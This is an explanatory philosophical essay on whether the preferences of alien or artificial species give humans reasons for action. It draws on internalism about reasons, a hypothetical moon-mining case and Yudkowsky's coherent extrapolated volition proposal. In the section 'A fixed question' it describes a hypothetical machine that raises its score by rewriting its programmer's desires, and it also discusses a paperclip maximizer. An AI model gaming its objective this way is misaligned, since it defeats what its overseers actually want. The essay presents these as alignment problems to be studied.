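# Do the preferences of a non-human intelligent species give us reasons for action?

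## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A reason for action, as philosophers use the term, is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. What other people want often seems to give us such a reason. For example, if a guest would like a glass of water, that is a reason to fetch one. Philosophers have long disputed where these reasons come from, mostly with humans in mind and sometimes animals. An intelligent species of another origin, whether it evolved on a distant planet or began as software in a laboratory, makes the dispute harder to avoid. It might want things that no human wants, and it might lack the feelings through which people ordinarily come to care about one another.

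### The exchange of 2011

In 2011 the blogger Luke Muehlhauser raised the question as a problem in designing AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI safety, had proposed that a powerful AI should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humans would want if they knew more and reasoned better, so far as those wishes agree. Muehlhauser asked why human wishes should be the only input. He suggested that the designers might have the machine find "all the reasons for action that exist" and act on those, whether or not they arose in human brains. He imagined a galaxy with five other intelligent species, taken over by a machine that was built to serve human values and did not serve the other species' interests at all. He asked whether that would be right and how we could find out.

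Yudkowsky asked in return what a reason for action is, and how a computer program would list them all. Muehlhauser began with the textbook answer, that a reason is whatever grounds an "ought". For example, a pedestrian ought to look both ways because she doesn't want to be run over. When Yudkowsky pressed him, Muehlhauser conceded that the textbook category might be confused and suggested listing motives instead. He said a program could do this scientifically, by studying the creatures it met as it spread through the galaxy and recording what each wanted and how strongly. He immediately added that this was an example, not a proposed solution, and that it did not reflect his own metaethics, his view of what moral claims are about.

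Yudkowsky answered with the Babyeaters, a species he invented. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening part of his story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human crew meets crystalline aliens whose adults eat nearly all of their young. A parent may spawn a hundred children, of whom one survives. The children have full-sized brains, can talk, and protest while the adults eat them. The parents love them and regard overcoming that love as a holy sacrifice, and the species' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". Scarcity no longer explains the practice, since the species could have modified itself to prevent all births but one and chose not to.

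Yudkowsky guessed that many philosophers would deny that knowing the Babyeaters evolved to eat babies is a reason to eat babies. Muehlhauser said he would deny it too, but he changed the wording from what the Babyeaters evolved to do to what they want, which is the more interesting claim. He said that their wanting to eat babies gave him no reason to do so, and noted that some philosophers think it gives even the Babyeaters no reason. Another participant thought it was a reason for the Babyeaters but gave humans no reason to let them carry on, because whether humans help or hinder depends entirely on humans' own reasons. When somebody asked whether the Babyeaters' desire was at least a reason to build an AI that would arrange its surroundings for baby-eating, among other things, Muehlhauser very much doubted it.

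None of this settles the question about the five species. A person can refuse to eat babies and still think it is wrong for a machine to ignore everyone except human beings. We need some terms to explain how both can be true.

### Kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses T. M. Scanlon's phrase "a consideration that counts in favour of" to distinguish normative reasons, which this report is about, from motives that merely explain what someone did. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be a reason to introduce it. If she introduces it because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company, his profits explain her act but don't count in its favour. Muehlhauser's imagined program could survey the galaxy and fully explain why every creature, including the minister,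 does what it does. That explanation would still leave open which motives are reasons, and for whom.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a fact count in favour of an act, which is why Muehlhauser could say that the Babyeaters' wish might be no reason even for them. On a simple desire-based account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would achieve something they desire. If Ronnie likes to dance, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go. By that standard, the Babyeaters clearly have reasons to eat their children. On a value-based account, the act has to achieve something worth achieving, so the Babyeaters may have no reason to eat their children.

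Most reasons are *pro tanto* reasons, which have some weight but can be outweighed by other reasons. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass somebody is a reason not to. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought to keep quiet, but the joke's being funny is still a reason to tell it. Sometimes, though, a consideration that usually has weight seems to have none. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action: Agent-Neutral vs. Agent-Relative*, gives the example of phoning a friend because the call will please him. Suppose his pleasure would be sadistic, a pleasure in the caller's misfortune. Particularists take such cases to show that pleasure can be a reason in some cases and no reason at all in others. Their opponents reply that the real reason was always that the call would give *innocent* pleasure. The Babyeaters' wish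 raises the same question. It may be a reason that the children's suffering vastly outweighs, or it may be no reason at all. Both views lead to the same conduct towards the Babyeaters, and they differ in practice only where a strange preference harms nobody.

A further distinction concerns whose reason it is. An *agent-neutral* reason is a reason for anyone at all to promote or prevent something, while the statement of an *agent-relative* reason refers back to the agent who has it. Thomas Nagel drew the line by writing out the principle behind each reason, and the phone call shows how. For any agent *p* and any act *A*:

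- if *A* would make someone happy, *p* has a reason to do *A* (agent-neutral);
- if *A* would make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has a reason to do *A* (agent-relative).

On Nagel's test, a principle is agent-relative if *p* appears in the condition after "if", and agent-neutral otherwise. Applying the test to preferences reveals an ambiguity in the claim that only human preferences count. The claim could mean that *p* has a reason to do *A* if *A* would satisfy a preference of a member of *p*'s own species. This principle is agent-relative, and it gives an alien a reason to favour aliens just as it gives a human a reason to favour humans. The claim could also mean that *p* has a reason to do *A* if *A* would satisfy a human preference. This principle is agent-neutral, and it has the odd result that a Babyeater has reason to satisfy human preferences but none to satisfy those of its own species.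 An argument for the first principle therefore does not by itself support the second.

Reasons may also depend on what the agent already cares about. An *internal* reason is one that an agent could reach, in Bernard Williams's words, "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has". Williams's essay *Internal and external reasons* (1979) calls those motivations the agent's "subjective motivational set". An *external* reason would hold whatever the set contained. Harrison and Craig's encyclopedia article on Williams, *Internal and external reasons* (1998), uses justice as an example. On Williams's view, the fact that justice requires an act gives people a reason to do it only if they want to be just. A believer in external reasons would say that it gives a reason even to someone who cares nothing for justice.

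The distinction between direct and derivative reasons matters most for the rest of this report. A *direct* reason comes from another being's preference itself, not from what the agent would gain by satisfying it. A *derivative* reason depends on something further, such as the agent's sympathy, a bargain or fear of retaliation. Suppose a tenant turns his music down at ten because the woman upstairs dislikes the noise. If her dislike is enough to give him a reason, that reason is direct. If he has a reason only because she would otherwise complain to the landlord, it is derivative, and he doesn't have it on nights when she is away.

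A few labels remain:

- A *moral patient* is a being that can be wronged, or whose interests count for its own sake. Most people would put a dog in this class and leave out a bicycle. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, ask in what circumstances an AI has moral status, they are asking when a machine would join the dog.
- *Speciesism* is the giving of greater weight to a being's interests because of its species, as when someone cares more about a human's toothache than about an equally bad alien one simply because a human has it. Its defenders often prefer the word humanism. A forum post, *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, coins a cousin of the term: anyone who extends moral concern to chickens and shrimp, it argues, can hardly exclude advanced aliens without "planetism".
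- *Preference utilitarianism* is the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. If three people want the window open and one wants it shut, all equally strongly and with nothing else at stake, the window should be open.
- A *paperclip maximizer* is an imagined artificial agent whose only final aim is that there be more paperclips. It would melt down a bridge if the steel made enough of them.

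### Three questions, and three things a reason might favour

The participants in 2011 treated at least three questions as one: whether an alien preference gives human beings any reason at all, whether that reason is direct or derivative, and how strong it is. The answers can vary independently. For example, the preferences of a hostile species with a large fleet may give human beings a very strong derivative reason but no direct one. There might also be a direct but slight reason to respect the preferences of a species too weak to help or harm anyone.

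Muehlhauser needed to know from the start how much weight each reason has, since he wanted a machine to build every reason into its utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes it would use to choose. Yudkowsky questioned whether there was a reason at all. The commenter who said that humans act on their own reasons was making a claim about where reasons come from. Even if that claim is right, it settles less than it seems to, because humans' own reasons may include a concern for what other beings want.

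The answers also depend on which action the preference is supposed to be a reason for. Someone's preference can be a reason to share their aim, to help with it or to avoid obstructing it, and it can be a reason for one of these without being a reason for the others. Suppose a friend wants to become a cellist. Her preference doesn't give anyone else a reason to take up the cello. It may well give us a reason to drive her to her lessons, and probably a stronger reason not to practise the drums next door while she plays.

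Yudkowsky asked whether to eat babies, which is a question about sharing the Babyeaters' aim. The answer was bound to be no, because hardly anyone thinks that a creature's wish to do something is by itself a reason for others to do it too. The question about an AI that would promote baby-eating was about helping the Babyeaters. The commenter who saw no reason to let them carry on was talking about obstructing them. That "no" is much better explained by the children's wish not to die than by the strangeness of the adults. If the adults had wanted to eat gravel, few people would have asked why humans should let them. The children are aliens too, so anyone who would intervene for their sake already treats what happens to a non-human species as a reason to act.

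### The moon case

So the Babyeaters are a poor test of whether alien preferences matter, because the horror of what happens to their victims obscures whatever small weight their wish might have. A better test would use a preference that can be satisfied without harming anyone. The following example was invented for this text.

A distant intelligent species wants a certain lifeless moon to stay as it is. Human beings want to mine it. They know what the species wants, but the species cannot trade with them or retaliate, and it will never find out what they did. Does its preference give human beings any reason to leave the moon alone?

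We assume that the humans know of the aliens' wish because some philosophers hold that a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if it falls within that person's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Judith Thomson's example of a man who comes home and flips a light switch. Through a coincidence nobody could foresee, this will badly burn a neighbour. Many people find it hard to accept that he ought not to flip the switch. A wish that no human had heard of would raise the same difficulty, which isn't specific to aliens.

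The other conditions rule out derivative reasons. If the species could trade, the miners might spare the moon for what they would get in return. If it could retaliate, they might spare the moon out of prudence. Both would be good reasons, but they would apply equally to a species whose wishes counted for nothing in themselves. The case also excludes discovery, because a species that learned of the mining might suffer. Most people already accept that suffering is a reason to hold back, so their reluctance to mine might come from that alone. Without discovery, the preference is still unsatisfied, in the sense that the world is not as the species wants it to be, but no member of the species feels this. People already disagree about a similar question, whether a dead woman's wishes about her garden bind the family that inherits it.

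One derivative reason remains whatever we stipulate about distance, because a miner may feel for the species or may be the sort of person who would be ashamed of going ahead. The preference could favour only restraint, not admiring the moon or guarding it. The ore might go into ornaments, or it might contain a metal that hospitals cannot do without, so restraint could mean a small loss or a large one. Someone who would give up the ornaments but not the metal thinks that the preference is a reason of modest weight, while someone who would not give up even the ornaments may think that it is no reason at all.

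In a variant of the case, the species finds out and is distressed, but everything else stays the same, and it still cannot do anything about it. Someone who sees a reason for restraint only in the variant is responding to the distress, not the preference. Others may see a reason in both cases but a stronger one in the variant, because they think the distress adds to the reason the preference already gives. The variant only works for a species that can feel distress. If a paperclip maximizer wants the moon for its iron but feels nothing when miners take the iron first, any direct reason to leave it the moon must come from the preference alone.

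## Reasons that depend on what the agent already cares about

If the miners leave the moon alone, it is probably because they care about the species that wants it left alone. Internalists about reasons think that this caring also determines whether the miners have a reason to leave it alone. On their view, another being's preference can give a person a reason only through something the person already cares about, or would come to care about after thinking well. The species' preference therefore gives no reason to someone whom no amount of good thinking would move, however strong that preference is.

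### From motivations to reasons

Bernard Williams's version of the view is the best known. He starts with a crude model, on which a person has a reason to do whatever would serve one of her desires, and then revises it, partly to handle false beliefs. In *Internal and external reasons*, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire explains why. Williams still denies that he had a reason to drink it, because his desire to drink what is in that bottle rests on a mistake. People can also have reasons they don't know about. A woman who wants to stay alive has a reason not to drink from the bottle even while she believes it holds gin.

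Another repair is to broaden the account of deliberation, which Williams thinks includes much more than finding means to ends. Someone with two aims that seem to clash may see that she can pursue one now and the other later, or she may have to decide which matters more to her. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would make it entertaining. Deliberation can also involve imagination. A person who vividly pictures what a plan would involve may stop wanting to carry it out, or start wanting something that had never occurred to her.

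Williams also allows deliberation to start from motivations other than ordinary desires. These can include "dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and various projects", and none of them has to be selfish. For example, a woman's loyalty to her old teacher can give her a reason to visit him in hospital this afternoon even if she doesn't feel like going.

For Williams, an agent has a reason to act only if sound deliberation could lead from these motivations to the act. He doesn't say that every desire supplies a reason, so the stock example of a man who wants to drink a saucer of mud doesn't refute him.

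### Three directors and a moon

Suppose three directors of a mining company have to vote on whether to mine the moon. Ruth has always felt for creatures unlike herself, and she would like the species to have what it wants. Victor cares about his family, his friends and the price of ore. He isn't sadistic, but no facts or reflection would make him care about the wishes of beings he will never meet. Mei has never thought about the species, but if she spent an evening imagining its life and what the moon means to it, she would find that she cared.

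According to internalists, the species' preference gives Ruth a reason to vote against the mine, but gives Victor none. Mei already has a reason too, even before her evening of imagining, because her reasons depend on what she would be motivated to do after sound deliberation. Ruth's and Mei's reasons are *pro tanto*, so a hospital's need for the metal could outweigh both. Victor may have another reason to vote with Ruth, perhaps because she is his friend and the mine would upset her. That reason would come from Ruth's preference, not the species'.

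Suppose that Ruth only wants to spare the aliens grief. The species will never find out about the mine, so leaving the moon alone won't spare anyone grief. If she thinks it will, she is in the same position as the man with the bottle in the petrol example. The species' preference gives her a reason only if she cares whether the species gets what it wants, whether or not it ever knows. People sometimes care in this way, for example when they carry out the wishes of someone who has died. But ordinary sympathy is often a response to how others feel, so there may be fewer people like Ruth than there seem to be.

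Mei's case is less definite. Imagining a strange creature's life can also destroy sympathy. She might discover that the species wants the moon for a purpose she doesn't care about, or that it has no feelings. It is also hard to say when imagining stops being deliberation and becomes a change of heart with no reasoning behind it. Williams says that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and he counts this vagueness in favour of his theory because he thinks our talk of reasons is vague in the same way. But this vagueness matters more with aliens than with neighbours. Almost anyone can imagine being a thirsty guest, but imagining a wish that no human has ever had takes many more steps and is less certain to succeed. For many people, there may therefore be no definite answer to whether the species' wish gives them a reason.

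Even Ruth's reason is derivative in the sense introduced earlier, because she would lose it if she lost her sympathy. If internalism is true, every reason that an alien preference gives a human is derivative in this way.

### Why Williams thinks there are no other reasons

Williams bases his argument on the example of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family would still say he has a reason to enlist if they knew this, so they must mean that he has one whatever he cares about.

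Williams asks what that could mean. If family honour is a reason for Owen, then Owen must be able to act on it, and it must be able to help explain what he does. It could do that if he came to believe that it was a reason. But then he would have to believe, roughly, that anyone who deliberated correctly would want to enlist, whatever he wanted at the start. Williams can't see what such deliberation would start from. He suspects that people who talk like the Wingraves often hope that the listener does care, deep down. If they have given up that hope and still imply that the listener is being irrational, Williams thinks they are bluffing.

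The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a weakness in this argument as philosophers usually read it. The argument assumes that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, and that nothing can motivate people unless they have a suitable desire. The first premise is plausible if it means only that the person would be moved if they were fully rational, or perhaps fully virtuous. The second is plausible only if it is about what could move people given their actual psychology. A more virtuous Victor would vote to spare the moon, but nothing can bring the actual Victor to do so. Williams's opponents can say that this is what is wrong with Victor, and that it doesn't show that the species' wish is no reason for him. The argument therefore makes internalism attractive to people who were undecided, but gives its opponents little cause to change their minds.

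### Does anything go?

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu thinks that internalism makes what matters depend on luck. He objects that, on this view, a father who felt nothing for his children would lack any reason to start caring, and so "anything goes". He was replying to Williams's defence of loyalty to the human species, but the objection applies at least as well to our reasons to care about a distant species, since hardly anyone starts out caring about one, whereas most parents love their children.

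Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Savulescu attributes to Williams a cruder theory than the one he held. Parents who feel nothing for a child now may have many ways of reasonably coming to care, and if they do, they already have a reason to care. An exhausted father might think about how completely the baby depends on him, or remember how much he had wanted a child. This seems a good answer for a father who resembles Mei, but not for one who resembles Victor, because Williams does deny that someone whom no deliberation could lead to care has a reason to care. Savulescu is right about what the theory implies in that case, however rare it may be.

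Williams would say that we can still call such a father cruel or selfish, and say that things would be better if he cared, but we can't show that he is irrational. Williams thinks irrationality is seldom what is wrong with selfish people. In later work he added that blame sometimes creates a reason where there was none, because most people want others to respect them. If Ruth blames Victor for his vote and he minds what she thinks, he acquires a reason to vote differently. The species is too far away to blame anybody, so it depends on people like Ruth to do it.

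To many philosophers this still seems too little, because they think that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever the person wants. The encyclopedia entry sets out the difficulty as a conflict between three claims:

- Some acts are wrong for everyone, whatever they desire.
- An act is wrong for someone only if that person has a reason not to do it.
- A person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of that person's.

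The entry's example is Hitler's order of genocide. If none of his desires counted against giving the order, these claims can't all be true. Different philosophers have rejected each claim. Gilbert Harman held that moral duties vary with the agent, and Philippa Foot argued in 1972 that an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it. Many others reject the third claim, and internalism along with it. On Foot's view, Victor can wrong the species by mining the moon even though he has no reason to stop. An internalist who agreed with her would still have to work out whether the mining is wrong, because the miners' reasons wouldn't settle it.

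Rejecting internalism wouldn't automatically strengthen the case for counting the aliens' preferences either. Grau points out that if some reasons don't depend on what anyone cares about, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity.

### Coherent eccentrics

Grau's reply works only where deliberation would reveal some concern for others. The philosopher Sharon Street has examined characters for whom it would not, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics (*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, 2009). They make no mistakes of fact or logic, and their aims fit together but are bizarre. One is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer.

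The paper's title refers to a man imagined by Derek Parfit who cares about his pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any agony he will suffer on a future Tuesday. On one reading, set out in the critical blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), his preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday bitterly regretting that he scheduled an agonising operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later selves would be in conflict. This makes him a poor test of internalism, because he already has a problem by his own standards. The ideal Caligula has no such problem, because he wanted people to suffer yesterday, still wants it today, and has thought it all through.

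Many people take Caligula to refute internalism, because they think he surely has a reason not to torture anyone. Street accepts that he may have none. She thinks that what matters to an agent is contingent, and she answers in part that we should set aside our sense of which sentences about him sound right. Stephen Finlay's work gives some independent support for distrusting that sense. He suggests that when we talk about reasons, we often have in mind the concerns salient in the conversation, which may not be the agent's own. People who feel for Caligula's victims will naturally say that the victims' pain is a reason for him to stop, and on Finlay's account they may be speaking correctly, but Caligula can ignore such a reason without being irrational.

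Accepting Street's conclusion is also less troubling than it first seems. Saying that Caligula has no reason to stop doesn't give him permission to continue. His victims have strong reasons to resist him and bystanders have strong reasons to help them, whether or not he has a reason to stop. Critics will still feel that something is missing, because they want to say that Caligula himself is ignoring something that counts against what he does, and internalists can't accept that.

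Philosophers who discuss these characters usually picture odd human beings. It is hard to believe that a human being could be as single-minded as the ideal Caligula, but easier to believe that a non-human could. The Babyeaters come close, and a paperclip maximizer would be an ideally coherent eccentric by design. Suppose the moon case were reversed, so that humans want the Earth's Moon left as it is and a much stronger species that will never have any dealings with us wants to mine it. If internalism is true, our wish gives that species a reason to hold back only if what its members already care about could lead them to some concern for us. If they are all like Victor, they have no such reason. This result is unwelcome, but anyone who accepts it for Victor has to accept it for them too.

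### Reasons that almost any desire supports

Mark Schroeder, who defended a desire-based theory of reasons in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), has a proposal that would make results like this rarer. Even if every reason depends on some desire, practically any desire may support certain reasons, such as the reason to check a map before setting out. Whatever travellers want, they are more likely to get it if they know where they are going. This would be true of a smuggler, a pilgrim or a paperclip maximizer looking for iron. If a traveller lost one desire, the others would still support the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such reasons as "massively overdetermined". If the reasons against wrongdoing were like this, an act could be wrong for everyone even though all reasons depend on desires, and we could keep all three claims.

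Schroeder's proposal might well cover alien species that can trade or fight, because almost anyone who wants anything has a reason not to make an enemy of a powerful neighbour. It is much less likely to cover the species in the moon case. Schroeder and Finlay raise this doubt in their encyclopedia entry, using human examples. It seems that someone could have desires that give them no reason to keep a promise to a person who can't retaliate, or to confess to a crime after a court has convicted someone else. The moon species is just as powerless, and nobody has promised it anything.

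Restraint might also serve other common desires. For example, an untouched moon might be useful to scientists. But that would be just as good a reason to leave the moon alone if the species wanted it mined, so it doesn't depend on the species' preference. A company might also worry that if it overrides others' wishes whenever it can do so without penalty, its customers will stop trusting it. That reason does depend on the preference, but it disappears if no customer would find out or if the agent has no use for trust. Schroeder's argument makes it plausible that nearly all agents share some reasons, but a reason to respect the wishes of the powerless seems unlikely to be one of them.

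### Who holds a value and what the value is about

Internalism does not imply that only human interests can have value for us, even though human beings do all our valuing. One participant in the 2011 exchange said that whether humans help or hinder the Babyeaters depends entirely on humans' own reasons. It does not follow that those reasons can concern only human interests.

Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, published in 1979, explain why this doesn't follow. They were defending an environmental ethic against the view that non-human things matter only so far as they serve human interests. They thought that an argument which people seldom spell out lay behind that view, and they spelled it out roughly as follows:

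1. Valuers' preferences determine what has value.
2. Valuers' interests determine their preferences.
3. The valuers are human beings.
4. Therefore human interests determine what has value.

The Routleys grant that the conclusion follows from the premises, and they think the first premise would be acceptable with some repairs. They doubt the third, because some valuers may not be human, but they mainly object to the second. They compare it to the claim that people's preferences always reflect their self-interest. In a familiar argument for egoism, this claim is combined with the premise that people always act on their own preferences, to reach the conclusion that everybody is always selfish. But a preference can be a person's own without reflecting her self-interest. The same is true of a group, and the Routleys give the example of an environmentalist who works to save a wilderness he never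 expects to see.

Someone might insist that he must have an interest in the wilderness, or he wouldn't bother. But then "interest" just means whatever he values, and the argument shows only that what people value depends on what they value. If "interest" means advantage, as it usually does, the conclusion would be important, but the second premise is false.

Ruth is in much the same position as the environmentalist. She is human, but she cares about what an alien species wants. If internalism is true, her reason has to connect with her own motivations, but internalism doesn't restrict what those motivations can be about. She could therefore vote against the mine even if no human gained anything from the moon's survival.

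The Routleys also reject the idea that the only alternative is to believe in values that exist independently of any valuer. A valuer can value something for its own sake, and people who hold that everything else matters only as a means to human interests already rely on this. If they say human interests matter because those interests serve some further goal, someone can ask why that goal matters, and eventually they have to say that something matters for its own sake. They then can't rule out in principle that a wilderness, or the wishes of another species, could matter for its own sake too.

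None of this gives Victor a new reason. But if enough directors are like Ruth, an all-human board acting only on its members' own concerns could vote to leave the moon alone for the sake of the species that wants it intact.

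## Whether "right" means what idealised humans would want

Suppose every director of the mining company were like Victor, who cares nothing for distant species and could never come to care. Internalists would have to say that the species' wish gave none of them a reason to spare the moon, but mining it might still be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's theory of what "right" and "wrong" mean would explain how. He thinks the words refer to a fixed standard, which we would find by idealising human values, working out what people would care about if they knew more and had thought for longer. The standard stays the same even if people come to want something else. An alien who rejects it is asking a different question, and so isn't mistaken about what is right.

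### A fixed question

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky explains the theory through a problem in designing AI. He imagines a programmer who tells a machine to do what he wants. The machine scores each outcome by how much of something exists and how strongly the programmer wants it. Twenty units of something he wants weakly score 20, and thirty units of something he wants strongly score 60. If the first thing is hard to obtain, the machine gets a higher score by altering the programmer's brain so that he strongly wants something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it.

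Humans don't judge futures in this way. If they did, they would be glad to have someone make them love whatever is easy to get. Yudkowsky compares us to a calculator that works out what 2 + 3 is. The flawed machine is like a calculator that works out what it will display. Any number it displays is then the correct answer, so it can never be wrong.

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky says that when he calls something right, he means that it does well on a very long list of questions, such as whether a child lived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. The list also includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them. Nobody could write out the whole list, but people use it constantly. On his account, killing would still be wrong if a pill made him want to kill people, because "wrong" refers to the standard he has now, not to whatever he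 would value after taking the pill.

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to state the theory precisely in an exchange with Yudkowsky. He proposed that for any person P, "I should do X" means that X answers a certain question, Q<sub>P</sub>. He asked what that question would be for Mary, an imaginary woman who values only her own pleasure but would be led by certain arguments to value everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that Mary's question includes both her present concern and her openness to those arguments, and that the ordinary word "should" refers to the conclusion those arguments would lead her to. Ord also asked about a series of changes, each acceptable to the person at the time, that ends somewhere the original person would have rejected. Yudkowsky called that progress, and said that parts of our civilisation might well horrify the ancient Greeks.

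The subscript in Ord's formula ties the word "right" to the individual speaker. Yudkowsky hopes that different people are largely asking the same question when they ask what is right, since humans share most of their psychology. If three people find a pie, it will occur to all of them to take a third each. If one of them insists on the whole pie, that doesn't change what is fair. Yudkowsky has no such hope for a paperclip maximizer, because he thinks no argument could persuade every possible mind.

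On this theory, a Babyeater who calls a parent good for eating its young and a human who calls the same act wrong both say something true, because each is talking about their own species' standard. Humans could still be right to intervene, since when they ask what is right they are asking about the human standard, and by that standard the children's deaths are terrible. Similarly, whether it is wrong to mine the moon depends on whether the human standard includes some regard for what other beings want. If it does, Ruth can truly say that the mining is wrong, even if no argument would persuade Victor, whose word "wrong" may then refer to something slightly different from hers.

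### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

CEV, the proposal that Muehlhauser questioned, would give a machine the task of acting on idealised human values. Yudkowsky (2004) described it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, four years before he published the theory of meaning, and warned that his ideas were still changing. Arbital's later online article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, fills in some of the gaps. The procedure is roughly as follows.

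1. The machine starts from the wishes of every human being now alive. This includes infants and members of uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out the dead, animals and aliens.
2. It idealises those wishes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so the machine concludes that he wants box B. A harder case is that Fred intends to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. The machine finds that Fred really acts from hatred, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. It therefore doesn't count the killing as something Fred wants. It also models how people would influence one another as they learned more together.
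3. It looks for agreement among the idealised wishes, but it doesn't just count heads. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.
4. Where the wishes conflict, the machine stays out of the matter. Nearly everyone would want not to become paperclips, so it prevents that. People will never agree on pizza toppings, so it leaves those alone. If human wishes prove too chaotic to predict at all, it shuts down safely or calls a programmer.
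5. The result can replace the procedure. For example, idealised humans could vote to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round, or to abolish CEV altogether.

Suppose this machine had to decide about the moon. Most people mildly want ornaments made from the ore, but one person in ten, after idealisation, feels strongly that the species should have its way, and that minority could win. The Arbital article predicts the same for animals. Few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence could provide almost anything else, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. The people who side with the species would find it harder to outvote the patients of a hospital that needed the metal. In either case, the species' wish has only as much weight as idealised humans choose to give it.

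### Why only humans supply the input

Muehlhauser challenged this restriction to humans by imagining a galaxy with five other intelligent species. Yudkowsky's main defence is that anyone troubled by the example is already expressing a human value. If someone recoils at the idea of a machine trampling on five species for humanity's sake, the machine would include that reaction among the human values it considers. If the reaction survives more knowledge and thought, and enough people share it, idealised humans would want the machine to protect the other species, and perhaps to count their wishes directly. If it doesn't survive, the objector was mistaken by her own standards.

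The Arbital article adds that it is safer to start with too few species than too many. Idealised humans can admit other species later, but designers who admit every mammal at the start may have no way to undo it. Idealised animals might also outvote humans and choose something dreadful, such as a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals. The wishes of unknown alien species could be as foreign to us as those of ichneumon wasps, whose larvae eat other insects alive.

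This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that CEV assumes only humans matter. The Routleys pointed out that human valuers in general can value things other than humans. But the defence doesn't guarantee that the objector's concern will prevail. CEV combines her concern with everybody else's indifference, so she may be right by her own idealised standard and still be outweighed.

### Would one person's values do as well?

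In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret imagines the head of an AI company announcing that the machine will idealise only his wishes. When other people complain, he tells them not to worry, because he cares about them, and if he ought to care more, his idealised self will. He might come to care about everyone equally after enough reflection, but he might not, and the people he left out would suffer for it. Moret also gives the example of a version of CEV that consults only men. He thinks that CEV puts animals and possible digital minds in the same position as the people excluded in these examples.

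The Arbital article accepts part of this criticism. Its first two reasons for leaving out animals, that including them might be a mistake and that they might want dreadful things, apply equally to humans outside the project. So the article relies on how people might react. Other humans can support the project, oppose it or get angry about it, while animals can't protest about being left out, and "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people with different aims might agree on without a fight.

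That is a derivative reason for counting other people's wishes, and it doesn't apply to anyone who is powerless. Infants and uncontacted tribes can't protest, yet CEV includes them. The article's reasons are that ignoring powerless living people would be the act of a jerk, that they will live in the future the machine creates, and that their relatives might take offence. Muehlhauser's five species would live in that future too, and it isn't obvious why ignoring them would be less the act of a jerk. A commenter on the article doubts that the boundary of who counts is obvious. Someone else might propose counting everyone who has ever lived, or weighting people by their present influence. Equal weights are an odd choice if the aim is to avoid conflict, because they take influence away from the people most able to cause trouble.

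Yudkowsky has a better argument for including all of humanity. He asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. They would never agree to adopt his values, but they might agree to idealise everyone's values. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he follows it.

If the Babyeaters were about to build such a machine, humans would certainly advise them to consult more than Babyeaters. By the same reasoning, human programmers should consult more than humans. A defender could reply that terrorists and Americans would probably move closer together as they learned more, whereas humans and Babyeaters might not. If a machine were based on the preferences of both species, there might be nothing they agreed on, or the result might be a compromise about how many children to eat. This is a serious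 objection to including the Babyeaters, but a much weaker one to including a species that only wants a moon left alone.

### Depending on how humans turn out

Even if the procedure includes every human, the fate of all other beings depends on human psychology. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only a fifth of humanity would be kind after idealisation. The rest might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, since the rule would not harm the majority. In 2004 he called this sort of outcome a real possibility. He still refused to build in a list of rights that would prevent it, because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. He would, however, allow someone to look at the result and switch the machine off.

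The Arbital article describes a more elaborate check. Idealised versions of the people who contributed to the project would vote on the result. If they rejected it, the machine would try again, leaving out any part of anyone's will that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they rejected the second result, the machine would shut down. One reason given for the check is that a rule allowing the majority to hurt artificial people would be unfair to those people. So the defenders of CEV also want some protection for non-humans that doesn't depend on the majority, although it still depends on the contributors.

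Yudkowsky replies that the protection has to come from human beings in some way, because anyone who calls humanity rotten is comparing it with something better that a human mind imagined. This is true, but it doesn't settle whose wishes the machine should consult. Yudkowsky used his own judgement to decide that other people's wishes should count from the start, and someone else could use hers to decide that aliens' wishes should too.

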